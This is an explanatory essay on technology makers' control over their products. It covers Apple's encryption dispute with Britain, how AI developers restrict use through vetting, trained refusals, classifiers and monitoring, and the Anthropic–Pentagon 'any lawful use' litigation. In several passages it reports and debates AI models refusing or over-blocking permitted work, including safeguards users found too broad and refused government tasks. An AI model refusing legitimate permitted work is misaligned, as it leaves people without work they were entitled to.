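Apple also stores backups, photos and other data in iCloud. By default Apple holds the keys, so it can give police readable copies when the law requires. Customers can turn on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys for most of this data on their own devices, so Apple can no longer read it. Apple still holds the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

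In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain its ability to help investigators. That February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. Martin writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature.

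In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. By October the *Financial Times* was reporting that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first legal challenge was dismissed because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

The British government would neither confirm nor deny any of this until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national-security cases, confirmed on 19 November 2026 that Apple had received a notice. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) did not reveal what the notice requires or decide whether it is lawful. The parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the law gives the government any power to regulate the privacy features a company offers.

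British customers who already use Advanced Data Protection can keep it for now, but they will eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud. Apple had not set a deadline as of 19 November, according to a MacRumors report cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The feature remains available to customers in other countries.

A company can't hand over data it is unable to read, but the British case shows that a government can order the company to stay able to read it. Apple couldn't read the data because of how it had designed the feature, and it could change that design later. Apple's remaining option was to withdraw the feature, much as an arms manufacturer may decline to make a weapon.

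### The argument for keeping no key

The case for makers giving up control starts with the claim that others will want any power a maker keeps to read or block what its users do. Outsiders may steal the power, staff may misuse it, and governments may compel the maker to use it. The maker cannot guarantee that only good requests will succeed. For some products, the harm from bad requests would outweigh the benefit of good ones, so their makers should not have the power at all.

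There is good evidence that outsiders steal such powers. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how unknown people used a feature meant for lawful wiretaps in Vodafone Greece's telephone equipment to wiretap 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

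Misuse by insiders is also well documented. Between 1996 and 2006, Telecom Italia staff appear to have taken money to enable the wiretapping of about 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists. The British notice shows that governments do compel companies to keep access. If Britain may require a key, China can demand one too, and a company that has built the system can no longer reply that no key exists.

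Even an honest company would find it hard to check police requests to unlock phones. Thousands of agencies around the world might send them, and the company would have to confirm that each request was genuine and that the agency lawfully held the phone. It would also have to decide which countries' courts to trust.

Giving police access would weaken the encryption itself. The usual proposal is to encrypt each message's key twice, once for the recipient and once for an official keyholder. But anyone who stole the official key could read every message it had ever covered, which is what forward secrecy is meant to prevent. Modern systems also often use the same key to prove that nobody has altered a message, so a keyholder could forge messages as well as read them. Going back to separate keys would make systems more complex and lead to more mistakes that attackers could exploit.

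The weakest premise is that the harm outweighs the benefit, because rejecting every key that could be stolen would rule out too much. Software companies keep secret keys that prove their updates are genuine, and attackers have used stolen ones. The Stuxnet malware, for example, relied on keys issued to legitimate companies. Nobody concludes from this that companies should stop signing updates. Abelson and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them between several people. Those precautions are impractical when police want fast access. The argument is therefore strongest against a power that many outsiders need to use often and quickly.

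### The reply from police and intelligence agencies

Investigators usually ask for targeted access, not the right to read everyone's messages. Before the San Bernardino case, James Comey, then the director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" that investigators would use openly and under court orders. He argued that companies should plan for lawful access when they design a product, because adding it during an investigation would be less secure and might be impossible. The British government points out that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels. It sees no reason to treat online data differently, and says that doing so harms the victims of terrorists and child abusers.

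The comparison with searching a house is imperfect, because searching one house doesn't weaken the lock on the house next door. The British government has a better argument based on Apple's default settings. Apple already holds the keys to most data in ordinary iCloud accounts, and it has helped the police for years. The government can ask why keeping that arrangement would be intolerable if it is safe enough for most customers. It also says that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and judges, not to "the boardrooms of technology companies".

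In 2018, officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to avoid key escrow. A messaging service could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation, like another member of a group chat. This would leave the encryption intact and target particular people. But the service would have to mislead its users about who was in the conversation, and every government could demand the same feature.

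Security officials disagree among themselves. Admiral James Winnefeld, then the second-highest-ranking American military officer, said he would rather have secure networks, even if they made the NSA's job harder.

The technical case against forcing every messaging service to give police access is persuasive. The technical case against requiring Apple to keep access to cloud backups is weaker, because Apple already accepts the risk of keeping that access for customers who use the default settings. That dispute is mainly about whether customers may choose more protection, which engineers have no special authority to decide. But a government that wants to take that choice away should at least defend its order in public.

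### How far the argument carries to AI

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control. It can't read what people ask the model on their own computers or cut them off, so nobody can force it to. When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from two hosted models in June 2026, the company could disable the models for everyone. It could not have disabled copies that people had already downloaded.

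But an encrypted app mostly hides what people are already doing, whereas a model can do some of the work. A burglar may use the app to plan a break-in, but it doesn't provide a way to defeat the alarm. A capable model could write an attack on the alarm company's computers and, with the right tools, carry it out. Criminals do sometimes use encryption directly, though, to lock victims' files and demand a ransom. Still, a developer that gives up control of a very capable model may lose the chance to prevent much more harm than a messaging company does. Developers have to justify giving up control model by model, and that gets harder as models become more capable.

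The free-speech argument also carries over imperfectly, because it fits the code that runs a model better than the model's weights. Fletcher protected source code because people write it for others to read. A computer produces the weights, and even an expert can learn little by reading the numbers. Researchers do study weights and share them to advance their work, so a court might protect their publication for other reasons.

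The developer of a hosted model normally has to process each request in readable form on its own computers, so it already has the kind of access that an encrypted messaging company avoids. Checking requests for harmful uses therefore adds less risk than building a new way into an encrypted app. A government could still order the developer to report users who ask about a protest, or to make the model refuse to discuss it. That risk is a reason to store fewer conversations and publish the rules for checking them, but not a reason to stop checking.

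A contract term doesn't create the security risk that a backdoor or remote off switch does, because a thief can't use it to read messages or shut down a system. This matters most for AI models installed on a customer's own computers. An allied army could agree in writing not to use a model for certain purposes but refuse a remote off switch, because an enemy could try to take control of the switch and the developer's own government could order the company to use it.

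## How AI developers restrict use

Developers of hosted models usually combine contract terms with checks on some customers, refusals trained into the model, automatic filters, and monitoring that can lead them to close an account.

Suppose a security company, with a hospital's permission, asks a hosted model to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network. A criminal who wants to extort the hospital might send an identical request.

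### Five layers of restriction

Both customers must first accept the developer's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also binds people who use Claude through other firms' products. It bans some uses for everyone and sets extra requirements for uses with a higher risk of harming individuals. A criminal will ignore the policy, but breaking it gives the developer grounds to close the account.

The second layer is vetting. Most customers need little more than an account, but developers ask for proof of identity and purpose before unlocking the riskiest abilities. The security company can name its client and show its professional certificates, which the criminal would have to forge.

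Third, developers train the model to refuse some requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers then train it to give more answers like the ones rated highly. Developers may also remove some material from the training data, as OpenAI did with some erotic text for GPT-4.

The fourth layer is a set of separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers as they pass. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that many users found these safeguards too broad, and an unvetted security company would probably have been among them.

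Finally, the developer looks for misuse in stored conversations. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many requests (Anthropic's *Covered Models*). Automated systems review the records, and the developer can then restrict or close an account.

None of these layers is reliable alone. Anthropic said in June 2026 that probably no developer could make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. It aimed to make successful bypasses narrow in scope or expensive, and to detect them quickly.

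The layers also work badly when the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, making this point. A model asked to analyse personal records lacks information about where they came from, and a model that suggests a target lacks information about whether a person will review the suggestion. In these cases the developer relies largely on the customer's promises.

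### Where the model runs

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. Filters, monitoring and account closure normally work only when the model runs on computers the developer controls.

| | What the developer can see | What it can block | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to store or review them | Single requests and whole accounts | The model, its filters and its terms, for all customers | Access, at any time |
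| **Installed model** | Only what the customer reports or lets it inspect | Only what the model's training, or any filter supplied with it, refuses | Nothing until the customer installs a new version | Updates and support, but usually not the copy |
| **Open-weight model** | Public copies and reports of misuse, but not private use | Only what the training refuses, until someone trains that out | Future versions only | Its own download page, but not existing copies |

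Even the developer of a hosted model may see less than the table suggests. Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud platform. OpenAI may then know less about who the user is and what a request is for, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Some business customers also have legal or privacy reasons not to let a developer store their data. Anthropic lets certain customers use its most capable models without having their data stored, though its filters still check their requests. It is introducing a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

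### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. He read their terms of service, model licences and any binding document these referred to. Going line by line, he recorded every distinct use each policy banned and counted 127 kinds in total.

All 30 developers banned breaking the law. The most common specific bans were on misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies, followed by invasion of privacy, discrimination and harm to children, each in 21. Only nine policies named political content and seven named weapons. Klyman suggests that some developers may worry more about politics and reputation than about harm, since more of them named misinformation than child sexual abuse material. But the general ban on breaking the law already covers that material because it is illegal, while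 most misinformation is legal and has to be banned separately.

Anthropic's policy had the most bans (69), and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the fewest (six). Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 bans and other developers averaged 20, although open-weight developers are the least able to enforce them. Klyman thinks this inability may be part of the reason, because a developer gives up little by adding a ban it can't enforce. Many open-weight developers had also copied the long standard list in a RAIL. The totals are a poor measure of strictness, since one broad ban can cover more than ten narrow ones.

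Twenty-two of the 30 policies forbade customers to train other models on the output or to build a competing service. Like Lexmark's single-use restriction on its cartridges, these terms mainly protect revenue, so a developer can't defend them by pointing to the harms listed in the same policies.

Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. He also saw little evidence that cloud companies selling models from several developers enforced each developer's different rules. He argued that the policies push responsibility onto users who can't always bear it. A ban on self-harm content makes sense for someone who spreads it, but not for someone in danger who asks a chatbot for help.

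OpenAI publishes figures on one kind of enforcement. In the first half of 2025 it sent 75,027 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. The company had gained users, let them upload images in more of its products and expanded its reviewing, so the rise does not mean that abuse grew at the same rate. The figures also don't show how many cases the company missed.

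### Changing rules for governments

The largest changes since Klyman's study concern governments, particularly armed forces. OpenAI had a ban on all military use in 2021, when Sarah Shoker, who later led its geopolitics team, joined the company. It deleted the ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024. *Usage policies* (2025) still forbids using OpenAI's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". But according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, customers may use the services for national security or intelligence if OpenAI approves first.

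Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. It doesn't rule out supporting offensive military operations or helping to choose targets, though it promises to examine targeting systems more closely. It also acknowledges that it may see little of what happens in highly sensitive settings. OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and that a private company is the wrong body to oversee them.

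In 2024 Anthropic began making exceptions to its usage rules, allowing selected government agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign-intelligence analysis. It still banned those agencies from using Claude for weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. In 2025 it relaxed its rules on political content for ordinary customers, replacing a broad ban on campaigning and lobbying with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting. Its latest policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

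Google promised in 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The promise limited what Google itself would build, and a separate policy covered its customers. The version of that policy in Klyman's study did not name weapons, but it forbade tracking people without their consent. Google revised the policy in December 2024 and reserved the right to make exceptions, including where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

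In November 2024 Meta exempted American defence and security agencies and their contractors from the military ban in its Llama licence, and in 2025 it extended the exemption to more allied governments. Days before Meta announced the first exemption, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model, so in practice the ban restricted the military customers most likely to ask permission.

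In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker calls these policies vague and changeable, which she thinks suits company leaders who want to keep their options open. She gives the example of a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open-weight models, reportedly to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. But the policy did not settle whether translating a commander's orders for armed drones counts as helping to build or use a weapon, so it is unclear whether the trial complied.

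Developers have a fair reason to keep revising their rules, because models change and nobody can foresee every use. This better justifies adding a ban when a new danger appears than leaving an existing ban unclear, especially for a customer that must decide whether it may rely on the model in a war.

### Who gets the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

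Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, and in June it added about 150 from more than 15 countries after working with the US government and others. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had used the model to find over 10,000 serious flaws, which is good evidence that it was useful to defenders, though Anthropic said that checking and fixing flaws had become the slow part of the work.

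Anthropic has since added a route that customers can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is for individuals and organisations that protect systems or analyse malicious software. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with the owner's permission. They must show evidence such as professional certificates or past reports, and can normally enrol up to 75 people.
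- **Specialized Access** is for tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the restricted model and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Vetting unlocks abilities that the public version has but that its safeguards restrict. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

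OpenAI at first presented its own programme as an alternative to choosing partners by hand. In April 2026 it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using identity checks and other objective criteria. OpenAI said that deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" was neither practical nor appropriate.

The two companies' methods now look more alike. OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier open to individuals and a Red tier only for approved organisations, and its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Paying more does not guarantee entry. OpenAI considers applicants' identity and intended use, but it also judges their merit by considering their ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

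The models had also become more dangerous. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

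Both companies also vet biologists, since a model that helps design a vaccine might also help design a weapon. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits an organisation to the research described in its application. The organisation must have a named person watching for insider threats and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks safety requires doing so.

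### Compared with a restricted drug

These programmes resemble the REMS for isotretinoin, the acne drug. In both, the maker enrols approved users before supplying the product, limits who may pass it on, and keeps checking afterwards. Anthropic also lets approved security firms use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work, such as a repaired program, and never instructs the model directly. This is roughly equivalent to allowing only hospital staff to administer a drug.

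However, the purpose is closer to that of an end-user certificate. Unlike most isotretinoin patients, a hacker who applies for a restricted model intends to harm someone else and has a strong reason to lie on the application.

No regulator ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to set up these programmes, though the US government helps review the top tier of Anthropic's. The FDA has to justify its strictest controls in public, whereas an AI developer sets its own threshold for restricting use, judges the applicants and decides when to lift the restrictions. Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but only to the same company.

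Restricting access gives developers considerable power over the security industry. According to Axios, they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, while their smaller rivals had to wait. Generic drug companies can now sue brand-name manufacturers that refuse to sell them samples, but no similar law covers access to AI models.

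The best defence of the developers is that a regulator would probably have been too slow. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so a head start was most useful to defenders in the first few weeks. Releasing the model to everyone would have given attackers access at the same time, and withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws unfixed. This is a strong case for letting a developer choose the first users in an emergency, but it weakens as the programme becomes a permanent system for deciding who may do certain kinds of work, because there is then time to set up an outside appeals process.

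### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company may be able to cut off a customer but not know that it should. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

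After a first investigation, Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own computers. After the August report, it hired an outside law firm for a second investigation.

This time the calls were on Microsoft's own servers, but the company did not open the files because it had promised its customers privacy. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's business records instead, such as accounts and internal messages. These supported parts of the report, showing that the Israeli defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and some AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including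 on cybersecurity.

By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings. The *Guardian* reported that they left the Dutch data centre within days of the August story, and that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft had enforced its terms without a court or the customer's consent, which Lexmark could never do with its toner cartridges. But Microsoft needed journalists' reporting to know where to look, and cutting off the service did not delete the recordings.

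Closer monitoring might have revealed the surveillance sooner, but Microsoft had good reasons not to read its customers' files. Hospitals, banks and other governments rely on the same promise of privacy, and breaking it to check on one military would give them all a reason to leave. Privacy International wants companies to publish their government contracts clearly enough for outsiders to check what the contracts allow. That would have shown the public which services Microsoft was selling to the ministry and on what terms, though not what was in the Dutch data centre.

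## The dispute over "any lawful use": may a vendor bind a government?

Microsoft cut off services to a foreign government's ministry that appeared to have broken the company's terms. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over whether a developer may limit how its own country's armed forces use its product, even for lawful purposes. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted a contract term letting it use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. The department responded by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain, and two federal courts disagreed about whether it could.

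### The two exceptions

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for such customers, and by January 2026 the policy also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and fires by itself.

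The department did not object to these bans at first. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

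Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The company also said that dropping the bans would contradict its "deeply held values". It was therefore defending both safety and moral limits. Better engineering might one day remove the reliability objection to autonomous weapons, but a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance easier.

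In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two bans should have had little effect on what it planned to do.

But the wording leaves hard cases open, which gave the department a reason to refuse them. An analyst who searches foreign messages will also find messages from Americans. Before running a very large search, the analyst would need to know whether it counted as mass surveillance, and whose interpretation would prevail if Anthropic disagreed.

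### The ultimatum and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the department needed a product the first would treat as a security risk.

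Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his announcement would have stopped a firm that made army boots from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

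The formal decisions, dated 3 March, were narrower. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on federal purchases of information technology. Each lets the department exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts.

Neither statute supports the boycott Hegseth had announced, and the government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for it. They also told Judge Lin that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Under a general licence, a contractor could even use Claude to help write software for a military system.

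Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He called the company hostile and said it posed an unacceptable risk to national security. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

### Did Anthropic ask to approve operations?

Michael said in his memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". This is a more serious charge than saying it insisted on two bans, because a company that approves operations one by one takes part in running them, while a commander can plan around a fixed limit.

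Michael later explained what he meant, saying that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. She described Michael's account as referring to an offer to permit exceptions.

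Both descriptions could be true of the same conversation. Suppose a warship faces more incoming missiles than its crew can handle, and the captain wants an AI system to fire at enemy launchers without a person approving each shot. Under a flat ban, the navy knows in advance that it needs a different system. If the vendor may grant exceptions, the captain might get permission, but only by calling the vendor during the attack. Allowing exceptions this way makes the ban more flexible but gives the vendor a larger part in the decision. A vendor could avoid this by letting the commander decide when an emergency justifies an exception and asking only for a report afterwards.

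The two sides also disagreed about a conversation during a military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, while talking to one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. The government's record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, that the use was legal, or that it was right. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and before the designations Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it.

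### The ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that officials had violated the company's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. The two bans had been in place for two years without raising concerns about trust. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons for treating it as a risk.

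The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin answered that the government also claimed to fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, accepting the terms would not have protected the company from the decision. She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without giving it notice or a chance to respond, although the government had shown no urgency.

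The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. That statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly, even if it is stubborn or irritating. She also found procedural faults. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such discussion. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

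Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She did not give Anthropic a right to sell to the Pentagon or to have its two bans accepted.

### The ruling for the government

Congress requires companies to challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue there as well. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

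On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

Section 4713 is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. The majority held that the department had ample support for finding such a risk. Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

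The evidence about refused tasks is weaker than it sounds. The incident the government cited repeatedly before Judge Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public-health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the government one. Anthropic helped fix the problem. But an accidental refusal may do as much damage as a deliberate one, and an army reasonably wants to know about such failures before a battle.

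The main objection to the majority's reading is that it could cover almost any AI developer, because the leading ones all train their models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe a different threat. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyers argue that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no sign of hostility or bad motive. That phrase is slightly overstated, since section 4713 also requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But those checks won't restrain the secretary much if courts readily accept his findings.

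The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains how one designation could fail and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The courts were also judging different acts. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, which came with insults and went far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713.

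They also disagreed about due process. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 expressly lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

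On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under section 4713 still stands, so Anthropic's win against the other designation has not reopened the Pentagon's systems to Claude.

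### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It agreed that the Pentagon could use them for any lawful purpose. But OpenAI also said the deal respected limits much like Anthropic's, ruling out the use of its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions.

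OpenAI's published wording tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. That is weaker than Anthropic's ban, because the Pentagon's policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not forbid autonomous weapons. In March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term that banned deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

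A limit that only repeats the law normally disappears when the law changes. OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes would not loosen it. If a court agreed, the department could not remove the limit by rewriting its own policy, which is a small part of what Anthropic wanted.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances. According to the district court, Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. He was criticising a rival that had just won a contract his company had lost, but filters do work badly when the harm depends on facts outside the conversation, as it often does in surveillance.

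The Pentagon therefore accepted a vendor whose filters might block a request and rejected one that had two contractual bans but no technical means to enforce them. The filters could hinder an officer in a hurry more than the bans would. The department may have objected less to limits than to a vendor claiming authority to interpret them. It may also have objected to Anthropic in particular, as Judge Lin concluded.

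The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the federal government, proposed its own clause in March 2026. The draft required vendors to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. This goes further than an ordinary "any lawful use" clause, because it could require a vendor to change how a model behaves as well as what its contract says. A benefits office has good reason to want software that completes legitimate work. But if a model refuses a task partly because it does the task badly, removing the refusal would just give the office bad answers.

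### The argument from democratic authority

The case against Anthropic's bans rests mainly on who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But a vendor that the military depends on creates serious uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

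1. Decisions about the lawful use of force belong to officials who answer to voters, legislatures and courts.
2. A vendor's condition on use moves part of those decisions to a private firm.
3. So vendors should not impose such conditions on a government.

Both sides accept the first premise, at least in general terms, and Amodei said so in his public refusal. An elected government can start a war, and voters can remove it for starting one badly, but they cannot remove an AI company's board.

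### Who decides what is lawful?

The first premise supports an "any lawful use" clause less directly than it seems to, because in practice the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. Judges may not consider the question for years, and may never consider it if the programme is secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk with the approval of a secret court. A leak revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that the statute used to justify it had never authorised it. A vendor that had supplied the search software under an "any lawful use" clause could have objected only by showing that the programme was unlawful, which would have been almost impossible before the leak.

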